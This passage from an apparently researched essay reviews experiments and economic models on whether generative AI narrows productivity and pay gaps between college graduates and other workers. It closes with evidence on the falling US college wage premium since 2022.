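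They differed more in how they asked the assistant for help. People with more education gave somewhat more detailed instructions about how to think through the problem and were about 7 percentage points more likely to begin with a very specific request. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to paste the assistant's text unchanged into their answer.

Cruces and colleagues think these habits help explain the remaining gap. The instructions plausibly do, although the differences are small and nobody randomly assigned people to write better prompts. I am less convinced about the pasting. Editing ChatGPT's text did not improve grades in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and people who edit may have understood the problem better to begin with.

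### Do the gains last without the AI?

The follow-up questions in Argentina tested whether people understood the answers they had submitted. Having used AI on the task raised the less educated group's follow-up score by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with a gain of 1.24 on the task itself. The more educated group's follow-up gain was smaller and could be due to chance. The education gap in follow-up scores fell from 0.30 to 0.20, but this could easily be due to chance. AI clearly narrowed the gap in the work people submitted, but there is no good evidence that it narrowed the gap in their understanding.

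In this experiment, using AI at least did not make people worse at working without it. Cruces and colleagues cite three other experiments, by Bastani and co-authors (2025), Shen and Tamkin (2026) and Liu and co-authors (2026), in which people who had relied on AI in place of their own effort did worse once they had to work alone.

Effort seems to matter in the Argentine data as well. Among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer than average on the task and those who spent less time submitted equally good answers. In the follow-up, however, the slower group scored 0.73 and the faster group only 0.07. The faster group had submitted a correct diagnosis minutes earlier, and many of them apparently couldn't explain it. The comparison isn't randomised, and people who take their time may remember more anyway, but it would be strange if time spent thinking made no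 difference.

The best evidence that some gains last comes from the customer support agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI tool went down, agents were still more productive than before they first used it, especially if they had used it for longer and followed its suggestions closely.

This is a more demanding test than the one in Argentina, where the follow-up came immediately and concerned the same problem. The larger effect might be because support agents get much more practice than someone who asks for one report and pastes it into a box. Agents see similar problems repeatedly and have to read each suggestion before sending it to a customer who may complain.

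Less educated workers could keep some of their gains after changing jobs or losing access to AI if it mainly teaches them, but if it mainly does the work for them, the gains go to whoever has the tool.

### When stronger users gain more

Some studies have found the opposite pattern. Otis and co-authors gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, the assistant had no clear effect on average revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well did better and those who had been struggling did worse. Roldan (2024) found that AI helped stronger participants more in a university debating competition. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) also lists an experiment on investment analysis in which AI increased inequality.

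The Kenyan result is the most troubling because the weaker entrepreneurs ended up worse off. Unlike a press release, business advice can't just be handed in. The owner has to choose the suggestions that suit the business and carry them out. A weak entrepreneur may be worse at both, and an unsuitable suggestion that sounds confident can cost money.

Debating is somewhat similar because a debater has to use the material live against an opponent. By contrast, in the experiments where weaker workers gained most, people could usually submit or send the AI's text unchanged.

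The findings of Daniotti and co-authors (2026) are harder to reconcile with the rest, because they studied software developers, as Cui and colleagues did. Using data on more than 160,000 developers, they found gains concentrated among the experienced ones, with little benefit for people early in their careers. Cui and colleagues assigned access to AI at random, which makes it less likely that the developers who had it were different to begin with. But they counted completed tasks at three companies, where developers used an early kind of coding assistant. Daniotti and co-authors covered many more developers and could be right about how developers use AI now. I would not treat the question as settled for programming.

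### A model of why the results differ

In 2025 *The Economist* suggested that the early studies used simple tasks, where AI helps weaker workers more, and that newer ones use complex tasks, where it helps stronger workers more. Benzell and Myers offer a different explanation. In their model, who gains more depends on which parts of a job the AI can do and whether the people who are good at those parts are also good at the others.

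Each worker in the model does a job with two tasks. In the simplest version,

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

The AI can do one of the tasks. A worker uses it only if it is better at that task than they are, and its skill then replaces theirs in the formula.

Suppose two analysts study data and present the results to clients. The weaker one has a skill of 1 at analysis and 4 at presenting, so her output is √(1 × 4) = 2. The stronger one has skills of 4 and 9, so his output is 6. The table shows what happens as an AI that can only do analysis improves.

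| AI's skill at analysis | Weaker analyst's output | Stronger analyst's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

At first only the weaker analyst gains, because the AI is no better at analysis than the stronger one. The difference in their output falls from 4 to 2. Once the AI is better at analysis than both of them, they both use it, and the stronger analyst's advantage at presenting adds more to output because there is more good analysis to present. The difference then grows and eventually exceeds 4.

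Benzell and Myers therefore warn against assuming that an AI which reduces inequality today will keep doing so. But the reversal in their model is a weaker reason to expect a rising college wage premium than it first appears, because they measure inequality as a difference in output and the premium is a ratio. In this example the ratio halves and then stays at 1.5 however good the AI gets. It would rise again only if good analysis made up less easily for a poor presentation than the formula assumes. Presenting would then increasingly hold the weaker analyst back, and the ratio would climb towards 9 to 4, the ratio of the two analysts' presentation skills. If good analysis made up for a poor presentation more easily than the formula assumes, the ratio would keep falling.

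The pattern changes if people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other. Suppose the more productive worker has a skill of 9 at analysis and 1 at writing, while the less productive worker has skills of 1 and 4. Their outputs are 3 and 2. An AI with a writing skill of 4 doubles the first worker's output to 6 and does nothing for the second. The AI helps the weaker writer, but this increases inequality because the weaker writer was already the more productive worker.

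People who are good at one cognitive skill are usually good at others. Among 1,618 employed Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between maths and verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. If graduates are better on average at most cognitive tasks, an AI that is better than the typical worker without a degree but worse than the typical graduate should narrow the gap between the two groups, which is consistent with the Argentine experiment.

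Skills may be related differently within a single firm than across the population. If a firm hires only people of about the same overall ability, its best analysts will be its worse writers, because anyone better at both would have got a job at a better firm. With perfect sorting, the model produces a negative correlation within every firm even when the correlation across the population is positive. Real hiring sorts people much less precisely, but this is still another reason not to apply results from one company to the gap between graduates and everyone else.

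The model can reconcile many conflicting results, but mostly after the fact, because few of the experiments measured people's skills at separate tasks, which would be needed to predict the results in advance. The model also assumes that workers always know when the AI is better than they are, so it cannot explain why anyone would do worse with AI. The consultants who trusted GPT-4's wrong answer did not know this, and the struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs probably didn't either. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the model leaves out skill in using AI, and that including it could change the predictions.

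### When AI does the whole task

AI was meant to assist people in all of these experiments, but it often did nearly all the work. About 64% of the people who used the assistant in Argentina pasted its full text into their answers, and in Noy and Zhang's experiment the people who used ChatGPT got no higher grades than ChatGPT's unedited text.

Benzell and Myers's model predicts no gap between two workers once AI is better than everyone at every part of their job, because both submit the AI's output. But this equality has little to do with making less educated workers more productive. If an employer gets the same report whoever asks for it, neither person is contributing much, and the employer may not need both of them, or either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that employers might eventually replace support agents with a more powerful system.

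In most jobs, some work would remain for people, and the gap would then depend on who does that work better. Someone still has to decide what an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, should do and whether to accept the result. The experiments give some reason to think stronger workers would be better at this. The more educated participants in Argentina gave clearer instructions, and the successful entrepreneurs in Kenya benefited more from the advice they received.

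However, giving good instructions matters less as AI gets better at working out what people want, and checking its work matters less as it makes fewer mistakes. People also don't reliably add much by checking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and co-authors (2024) of more than 100 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

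Some of the remaining work also depends on knowledge that a degree does not provide. In Noy and Zhang's follow-up survey, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers. A worker without a degree who has dealt with the same customers for ten years may know more about them than a new graduate. But an employer can give an AI system its customer records, so this advantage may not last either.

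These early assistants are a poor guide to how agents will affect the education gap. Noy and Zhang used GPT-3.5, and even the GPT-4.1 model in the Argentine experiment dates from April 2025. A better test would give current agents to more and less educated people and ask them to solve a loosely defined problem for which they must find the information themselves. It should also have the agents attempt the problem on their own. Otherwise, if the two groups did equally well, researchers could not tell whether AI had raised the less educated group to the level of the other or had made both groups unnecessary.

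## When does a narrower gap in output become a narrower gap in pay?

A worker without a degree who produces as much as a graduate may still not earn as much. Pay also depends on how many other people can do the job, how much of the product customers want, and whether a machine could do the work. If AI lets a worker paid $25 an hour write the same report as a graduate paid $40, competition could raise the first worker's pay, lower the graduate's, or lower both.

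The law can also preserve a pay gap. Suppose AI helps nurses diagnose illnesses as accurately as doctors. If the law lets only doctors diagnose, hospitals still need them for that work, so doctors keep their higher pay. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect the medical profession to resist changing such rules. If the rules did change, nurses would probably earn more and doctors less.

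### Which tasks the machine takes over

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. But *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows that pay in the two jobs then moved in opposite directions. The table gives average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

| | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
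| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Their explanation is that every job combines expert tasks, which take training, with simpler ones, and that a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic. The clerks who remained spent more time on difficult reconciliations, which fewer people could do, so their pay rose. In warehouses, scanners and software took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part of the job. The remaining work was counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do.

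In a simple example, a clerk types in records, which anyone can do, and reconciles accounts, which takes training. Each task takes half an hour per account, so the clerk finishes one account an hour. Customers pay $25 per account, and competition between employers makes that the hourly wage. There are 200 trained clerks, and untrained people earn $20 an hour elsewhere. Free software then takes over one of the two tasks. The elasticity of demand is 2, so customers want twice as many accounts if the price falls by 29%.

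| | Before | Software does the typing | Software does the reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the job | Trained clerks | Trained clerks | Anyone |
| Accounts per clerk per hour | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of clerks | 200 | 200 | 625 |
| Price per account | $25 | $17.68 | $10 |
| **Hourly pay** | **$25** | **$35.36** | **$20** |

If the software does the typing, only the trained clerks can do the rest. They finish twice as many accounts, and although the price falls, each clerk brings in more money than before. If the software does the reconciling, newcomers keep taking up the job until it pays no more than the $20 they could earn elsewhere.

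The software makes each clerk exactly as productive in both cases. When it does the reconciling, trained and untrained people also produce the same amount and earn the same wage. But the untrained workers earn no more than before, so the gap has closed only because the trained clerks lost $5 an hour. Most of the benefit goes to customers.

The pay rise in the other case depends on customers wanting many more accounts. If they wanted only 200 an hour, whatever the price, 100 clerks could do all the work, and the other 100 would have to leave or compete for those jobs. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that demand responds strongly to price, but acknowledge that accounting jobs could also have been lost because demand was already met. Average pay may also have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left, in which case those who stayed gained less than the table suggests.

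To test the idea more broadly, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, counting a word as expert if it is rare and appears mostly in one field, as "elasticity" does in economics. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%, and its employment tended to fall relative to other occupations. When an occupation gained tasks, pay and employment both tended to grow.

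The link between expertise and pay is statistically solid, but changes in expertise account for less than 4% of the variation in pay growth across occupations. The vocabulary measure is crude, and gives managers low scores because descriptions of their work are vague. In 1980, the jobs of people with four-year degrees scored only 0.29 standard deviations above those of high-school-educated workers. If each standard deviation adds 18% to pay, graduates would earn about 5% more, so this measure captures very little of the college wage premium. The mechanism is more useful for explaining why some graduate jobs might lose their advantage while others keep it.

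AI could have both effects within one profession. Routine coding is a side task for senior software engineers but the main skill of junior ones. If AI takes over that work, senior engineers can spend more time on design. Autor and Thompson therefore expect senior engineers' pay to rise and junior engineers' pay to fall, possibly with more people entering junior jobs.

Their model leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had types of jobs introduced since 1970. New work pays more because it needs expertise that few people have. If AI creates enough of it and graduates learn it first, their pay premium could last even as AI takes over their old tasks. But the workers AI displaces may not be the ones who get the new jobs, just as few displaced factory workers became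 programmers.

### How many more people could do the job?

In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) estimate how much easier AI could make it to enter different occupations. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations by how much training each task requires, then rate them again assuming the worker has a capable AI assistant. They also removed tasks that AI could do almost entirely by itself, about a fifth of the total. They then averaged the ratings for the remaining tasks to estimate the training each occupation would require with AI.

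They then counted how many workers would meet the new requirement but not the old one. For the average occupation, this came to 11% of the whole workforce. They also estimated that AI would save 17% of working time in the average occupation.

The share of a job's tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to how many more people could enter that job. AI can do about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these include grading and preparing course materials, which are among the harder parts of the job, and almost 30% of the workforce would newly qualify. For aerospace engineers, they are mostly record keeping and other simpler work. Few people are close to qualifying as aerospace engineers anyway, so almost nobody would newly qualify.

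In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, higher productivity raises pay and new entrants lower it. For a single occupation, the change in pay is roughly

change in log pay ≈ [(λ − 1) × productivity gain − inflow of workers] ÷ (λ + ε)

The inflow is the number of people who would enter the job at the old wage, divided by the number already in it. λ (lambda) is how readily buyers switch between the products of different occupations, and ε (epsilon) is how strongly higher pay attracts workers.

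Hosseini and Lichtinger set λ to 5. At that value, a 17% productivity gain raises pay unless the inflow exceeds 68% of the existing workforce. If λ were 2, an inflow of 17% would cancel the pay increase. Whether AI raises or lowers pay in a given occupation could therefore depend on the value of λ, which they chose by convention and did not estimate.

The table shows their results for inequality between occupations after workers have moved to new jobs.

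| | Variance of log pay | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | |
| Easier entry only | 0.187 | −7% |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | +26% |
| Both | 0.230 | +14% |

Easier entry alone helps the lowest-paid occupations, because some people leave them for better jobs and those who stay become scarcer. It hurts occupations in the middle and upper middle, while the highest-paid occupations are mostly safe because few people are close to qualifying for them. But the productivity gains are larger in better-paid occupations, and they outweigh the effect of easier entry.

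Moving between occupations also takes time. In a second version of the model, AI reduces the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. This eventually lowers inequality between occupations by about 9%, with four-fifths of the drop coming within nine years. This version leaves out the productivity gains, so the result is not a forecast that inequality will fall.

The ratings are the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to check a language model's guess about how much training a job would need with AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the ratings fit existing measures of skill and patterns of AI use, but this mostly supports the ratings of jobs as they are now. They also cite a study of job advertisements in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026). After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose for jobs where automation raised the expertise required, but not for jobs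 where automation lowered it. This fits the theory, although the theory predicts that pay would fall for jobs that came to require less expertise.

Another model, by Althoff and Reichardt (2026), gives a more equal outcome. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that in this model AI raises productivity about equally across the pay scale, and that making tasks simpler strongly reduces inequality. The two models disagree mostly about who becomes more productive, and studies of actual workplaces could help settle that question.

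None of these figures measures the college wage premium, which also depends on how many graduates work in each occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model also leaves out firms that replace workers with AI. When they include such firms, inequality can rise sharply or fall, depending on how easily AI replaces people and what it costs.

### When AI competes with graduates and robots with everyone else

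Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*, put replacement at the centre of their model. Cognitive work (C) comes from graduates and AI, and manual work (M) comes from people without degrees and robots:

C = [c × graduates^φ + (1 − c) × AI^φ]^(1/φ)

M = [m × non-graduates^θ + (1 − m) × robots^θ]^(1/θ)

Output = K^α × [b × M^γ + (1 − b) × C^γ]^((1 − α)/γ)

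K is traditional machinery, and b, c, m and α are weights. φ (phi) measures how easily AI and graduates can replace each other, θ (theta) does the same for robots and non-graduates, and γ (gamma) for cognitive and manual work. The elasticity of substitution between AI and graduates, for example, is 1 ÷ (1 − φ).

If each worker earns the value of the output they add, then

graduate pay ÷ non-graduate pay = constant × [graduates^(φ−1) × C^(γ−φ)] ÷ [non-graduates^(θ−1) × M^(γ−θ)]

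AI affects this ratio only through C. More AI raises C, which lowers the ratio only if C's exponent, γ − φ, is negative. The premium therefore falls if φ is greater than γ, meaning that AI can replace graduates more easily than manual work can replace cognitive work. The premium rises if γ is greater and stays the same if the two are equal.

Bloom and colleagues assume, but do not estimate, an elasticity of substitution of 2 between AI and graduates and 1.5 between cognitive and manual work. The graduate premium falls in their model because the first number is larger than the second. Bengali and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 6 between graduates and high school workers. If that replaced the 1.5, the premium would fall only if AI's elasticity with graduates were above roughly 6, which is a much harder condition to meet. This is because when employers can easily swap the two groups,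 AI that competes with one also competes with the other.

In the simulation, graduates earn 2.00 times as much as non-graduates without AI and 1.52 times as much when the stock of AI is worth twice the stock of robots.

The size of this fall means very little because it depends on the units. The formula adds people to dollars, using weights that Bloom and colleagues chose. Their figures can be reproduced with workers in millions and AI in millions of dollars. With AI in billions of dollars and the same weights, the same amount of AI lowers the premium by only about 1%, compared with 24% in their simulation. The condition for a fall doesn't depend on the units.

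Robots raise the premium in the simulation because they compete with people who don't have degrees. Fast progress in robotics could therefore offset AI's downward effect on it.

### When should a government tax AI?

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay. The government wants to help the lower-paid group, but better-paid workers may cut their hours to qualify.

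Suppose cognitive workers earn $40 an hour and manual workers earn $25. A manual worker makes $1,000 in a 40-hour week, which a cognitive worker can make in 25 hours. If AI lowers cognitive pay to $30 an hour, making $1,000 takes the cognitive worker about 33 hours. Cutting back hours then becomes less tempting, so the government can redistribute more. The best policy at this stage is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery.

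The advice reverses when manual workers become the better-paid group and might cut their hours to collect support. More AI would then widen the pay gap and make cutting hours more tempting, so the government should tax AI and subsidise traditional machinery and manual work. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not change either conclusion.

The paper describes the turning point as when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. This is loose, because workers in the model can't change type, and the formal condition concerns manual workers' temptation to cut back. American graduates still earn about 75% more than high school workers, so the turning point looks distant, although these two groups don't exactly match the model's cognitive and manual workers.

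Everyone in this model belongs to one of the two groups of workers, so nobody lives only on profits from AI. The model therefore can't address one of the most common reasons for wanting to tax AI, that its owners may end up with most of the income.

### When AI can do nearly all work

Ownership matters most if AI can do everything that people are paid for. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power grows without limit and AI can do any job given enough of it. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

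The model separates bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and live entertainment may be supplementary. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because using computing power for it would be wasteful.

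People still earn wages, since computing power is scarce and a person who does a task frees some of it for other uses. In work that AI also does, the wage settles at

wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

When people and computers both do the same kind of work, the hourly wage equals the cost of the computing that would replace an hour of it. If that computing costs $12 for an analyst and $30 for a plumber, the analyst earns $12 an hour and the plumber earns $30. Work done only by people pays less than the computing would cost, because otherwise firms would automate it.

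The part of the college wage premium that comes from scarce cognitive skill would then disappear, but graduates and non-graduates could still be paid differently. A degree would still raise pay if it taught skills that take a lot of computing to reproduce. If manual skills took more computing to reproduce than the skills a degree teaches, the premium would turn negative.

As computing grew, labour's share of income would shrink towards zero even if nobody's wage fell. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing. If the economy has 100 units of computing, workers get half of all income. With 900 units they get a tenth, and with 9,900 they get a hundredth. In rich countries today, workers receive around 60%, according to Autor and Thompson.

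Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. The argument depends on people and computing being the only scarce resources. If the workers also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid AI firms for them, and wages could fall.

Even where the argument holds, it applies only to wages as a whole. A particular profession loses its scarcity premium when AI takes over the last of its tasks. Pay changes gradually if computing power is the main limit on automation. If the main limit is instead knowing how to automate the work, pay can drop suddenly after a breakthrough, while people whose work AI can't yet do earn unusually high wages. Inequality among workers could therefore rise sharply before the old premium disappears.

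At the end of this process, the college wage premium would be a poor measure of inequality, because most income would go to the owners of computing power. Whether those owners deserve it is a separate moral question. Restrepo suggests redistributing the income or treating computing power as a public resource. Autor and Thompson prefer giving everyone a share of productive assets from birth, partly because a basic income would need continued political support.

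### What would tell the models apart?

A falling premium would fit several of these models, so other evidence has to separate them.

| Model | Main assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and Thompson | Workers must do every task that machines don't | Changes in expertise move an occupation's pay and employment in opposite directions |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | AI reduces the training that jobs require | People enter better-paid occupations with less retraining, and pay there grows less than productivity gains alone would imply |
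| Bloom and colleagues | AI competes mainly with graduates | When AI gets cheaper, firms that can use it spend less on graduates relative to other workers |
| *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* | AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay | The pay gap narrows most where firms adopt the most AI, and eventually reverses |
| Restrepo | AI can do all work and computing keeps growing | Pay for a skill settles near the cost of replacing it with computing, while labour's share of income keeps falling |

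Junior programmers' pay and employment are a useful test of how AI affects their work. If AI mainly makes the job easier to enter, pay should fall and employment should rise. If it mainly replaces junior programmers, both should fall. If it makes them more productive and customers want much more software, both could rise. Levy Yeyati and colleagues' model also predicts that pay should depend less on schooling and more on experience.

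In pay figures for programmers as a whole, a fall in junior pay might cancel out a rise in senior pay, so researchers would need to follow the two groups separately and record which tasks AI has taken over in each. They would also need to know whether newcomers have less training than before, since an employer can cut junior pay in a weak job market even if AI hasn't made the work easier.

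## Has AI lowered the college wage premium since 2022?

The American college wage premium has fallen since 2022, and AI is probably part of the reason. The most direct estimate links a little over a quarter of the fall to AI. That estimate is based on a correlation, and other changes in the same years could explain much of that correlation.

### How far the premium fell

The main evidence comes from José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted. They find that the college wage premium fell by 5.1 log points, from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. Graduates went from earning 87% more than other workers to earning 78% more.

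"Other workers" here means everyone without a bachelor's degree, including people with some college. The premium was about 51% in 1979, peaked in the mid-2010s and is now back at its mid-1990s level, according to *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026), a College Investor news article about the study.

More than half of the narrowing came from raises for people without degrees. After inflation, their hourly pay rose about 3.3% between 2022 and 2026, while graduates' pay fell about 2%. This split doesn't show how much AI contributed, because nobody knows how fast either group's pay would have grown without it.

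The study also uses the supply-and-demand model to infer what happened to employers' demand for graduates. Rearranged, the model gives

change in relative demand = σ × change in premium + change in relative supply

where σ is how readily employers swap graduates for other workers. The premium fell by about 1.3 log points a year. Suppose the relative supply of graduates grew by 2% a year, roughly its average from 1999 to 2017. With a σ of 1.62, relative demand then shrank by only 0.1% a year. With a σ of 6, it shrank by almost 6% a year.

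Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call this the "first sustained negative relative demand growth" in a series that starts in 1914. "First" is doubtful, because Goldin and Katz had already calculated that demand shrank in the 1940s. If σ is low, demand may not have shrunk this time. But demand was growing by more than 2% a year before 2017, and that growth has stopped by all of these estimates.

### The share linked to AI

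To measure AI's role, the study scores each occupation from 0 to 1 by how much of its work a large language model could speed up. Wages grew more slowly after 2022 in occupations with high scores. By 2026, a score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with wages about 8% lower (a difference of 0.086 in log wages).

The average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 and the average non-graduate's scored 0.302, so only part of that drop affects the gap between them:

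- Difference in exposure: 0.473 − 0.302 = 0.171
- Effect on the premium: 0.171 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0147
- Share of the fall: 0.0147 ÷ 0.051 ≈ 29%

The abstract gives 28%, presumably from unrounded figures, and The College Investor reports a range of 28% to 32%. Without that part of the fall, the premium would have dropped from 87% to about 80% instead of 78%. The study doesn't explain the remaining 70% or so.

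Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call their evidence "noncausal". The Marginal Revolution post rejects AI as the cause but gives no reasons.

The 28% could be too high. Many of the least exposed jobs, such as cleaning and moving furniture, are badly paid. If pay at the bottom rose for reasons unrelated to AI, wages would have grown more slowly in exposed occupations even without AI, and the 28% would include a difference that AI didn't cause.

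The estimate could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI affects everyone in an occupation equally. If AI shrinks a graduate's advantage over colleagues without a degree, the premium falls further than the calculation shows. Workers without a bachelor's degree make up 37% of workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025).

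### Why AI might make schooling worth less

Levy Yeyati and colleagues study this second possibility, the pay gap between people with more and less schooling in the same occupation. In their model, workers get codified, or teachable, knowledge mostly from school and practice-based knowledge, such as a surgeon's sense that tissue is under the wrong tension, mostly from experience. AI then adds the same amount of codified knowledge to everyone in the occupation:

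wage = constant × F(worker's codified knowledge + AI's codified knowledge, practice-based knowledge)

If two colleagues have equal experience but 10 and 8 units of codified knowledge, and F is the square root of experience times codified knowledge, the better-educated one earns √(10 ÷ 8), or 1.12, times as much as the other. If AI adds 10 units of codified knowledge to each, they have 20 and 18. Both then produce more, but the better-educated one earns only 1.05 times as much.

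More generally, the model gives

return to schooling = λ × θ × h

λ is how fast a year of school increases a worker's codified knowledge, θ is codified knowledge's share in producing output, and h is the share of that knowledge that comes from the worker and not from AI. AI lowers h. It can raise θ if codified knowledge easily replaces practice-based knowledge, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues prove that this never fully makes up for the fall in h.

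The prediction for experience also assumes that codified knowledge and judgment complement each other, so judgment becomes more valuable when codified knowledge is easier to get. Workers pick up judgment fastest at the start of their careers, so the early years of experience should raise wages more than they used to. However, some experience consists of routines that AI makes obsolete, which can reduce the wage gains from later years.

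The model depends heavily on the assumption that AI supplies only codified knowledge. But the customer support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had learned from the best agents' conversations, and what it learned looks more like practice-based knowledge. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that models by Ide and Talamas (2025) and by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) make the opposite assumption. If AI can learn judgment too, experience may not keep its value.

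### Did schooling lose value in exposed occupations?

The wage data broadly fit the model. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used an American household survey from 2018 to June 2026. Their exposed group includes software developers, accountants and secretaries, and their comparison group includes truck drivers, waiters and cleaners.

An extra year of schooling raised pay in the exposed occupations by 7.5 log points before ChatGPT's release and by 6.9 afterwards. The return stayed at 1.7 in the comparison group, so the estimated effect is a fall of about 0.55 log points, or about 7% of the original return. The pay advantage from four extra years of schooling drops from about 35% to 32%. In the model, AI could cause this fall by supplying only about 7% of the codified knowledge in these jobs, if θ stays the same.

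The return to experience changed as predicted. For workers three years into their careers, the return to another year rose by 0.26 log points. It barely changed at fifteen years and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five. The effect turns negative at about 18 years in the main version, but this point ranges from 13 to 19 years under other assumptions about how pay grows with experience. The late-career result is less reliable because the two groups showed signs of diverging before the release.

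The table shows how the schooling estimate changes under different checks, in log points per year of schooling.

| Version | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 | ±0.37 |
| Pretend release date of January 2020 | −0.02 | ±0.43 |
| Same cap on recorded pay throughout | −0.53 | ±0.35 |
| Census figures for top earners taken as exact | −0.09 | ±0.39 |
| No computer or mathematical occupations | −0.49 | ±0.39 |
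| Second-lowest exposure quarter against the lowest | −0.49 | ±0.35 |
| Exposure to language models only | −0.14 | ±0.31 |
| Exposure to image generation only | −0.70 | ±0.35 |

The pretend release date is a placebo test. If the method produced false effects whenever something disrupted the labour market, it should have produced one at the start of the pandemic, and it didn't.

The next two checks concern top-coding, the practice of hiding very high earnings to protect people's privacy. Until March 2023, the survey capped recorded earnings at $2,884.61 a week, about $150,000 a year. The Census Bureau then began replacing that cap with the average pay of the top 3% of earners. The change came months after ChatGPT's release and mostly affects exposed occupations, where 11.5% of pay records are top-coded, compared with 0.7% in the comparison group.

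Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore treat a top-coded worker as earning at least a certain amount and estimate the rest statistically. Applying the old cap to every year gives almost the same answer as the main estimate, so the new rule alone probably did not create the result. Treating the new Census figures as exact nearly eliminates the effect. This test is harsh because it assigns the same pay to every top earner in a given month, which erases any pay differences by schooling among them. Still, the size of the estimate depends on assumptions about people whose actual pay the survey doesn't report.

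The comparison between the two least exposed quarters is more troubling, because AI was expected to have little effect on either, yet the estimate is nearly as large as the main one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the returns to schooling in these two groups were already converging before ChatGPT, while the main comparison shows no such earlier trend. This is a fair defence, but it means that something other than AI can produce a fall of this size.

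The effect is largest when the ranking uses exposure to image generation, and small and statistically indistinguishable from zero when it uses exposure to language models alone. If ChatGPT were the cause, exposure to language models should matter most. The two rankings overlap a lot, so this is only a mild objection to that explanation. A separate ranking, based on how much a language model could speed up each task, gives an estimate of −0.42.

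If AI were the cause, the effect should probably also have grown as more workplaces adopted it. Instead, the estimated fall shrank from 0.91 log points in the first year after the release to 0.35 in the second and 0.12 in the third, then rose to 1.01 in the fourth.

A deeper problem is that workers in the comparison group generally have less schooling. Exposed occupations average between 13 and 19 years, and the others between 10 and 14. If the value of a master's degree fell for a reason unrelated to AI, the measured return would fall among accountants but barely change among truck drivers, and the method would attribute the fall to AI.

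A working paper by Absawy (2026) combines the same survey with data on AI exposure and finds that the education premium rose. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suspect that the paper mishandles top-coding, which would inflate graduates' pay after April 2023. They are probably right that this matters, but I would still be cautious because two studies of the same survey have opposite results. The return to schooling in jobs exposed to AI probably fell somewhat, but the case that AI caused the fall is weaker.

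### Pay in exposed occupations

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, the other paper by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, compares whole occupations within knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and professional services. Besides the 4.9% decline in official data, it finds larger drops in a database built from job advertisements and online CVs. By 2026, moving from low to high AI exposure was associated with an 8.7% fall in advertised pay and a 10.8% fall in the pay of new positions. Pay for new jobs usually reacts faster than pay for existing ones, which is consistent with the larger drops. Unlike the advertised wages, the figures for new positions are partly the database company's own estimates.

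Junior positions lost about 7.5% and mid-level positions 3.2%, while the change for senior positions was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Junior employees over 40 were affected at least as much as those in their twenties, so low rank seems to matter more than youth. Controlling for the education and experience of new hires hardly changed the overall estimate.

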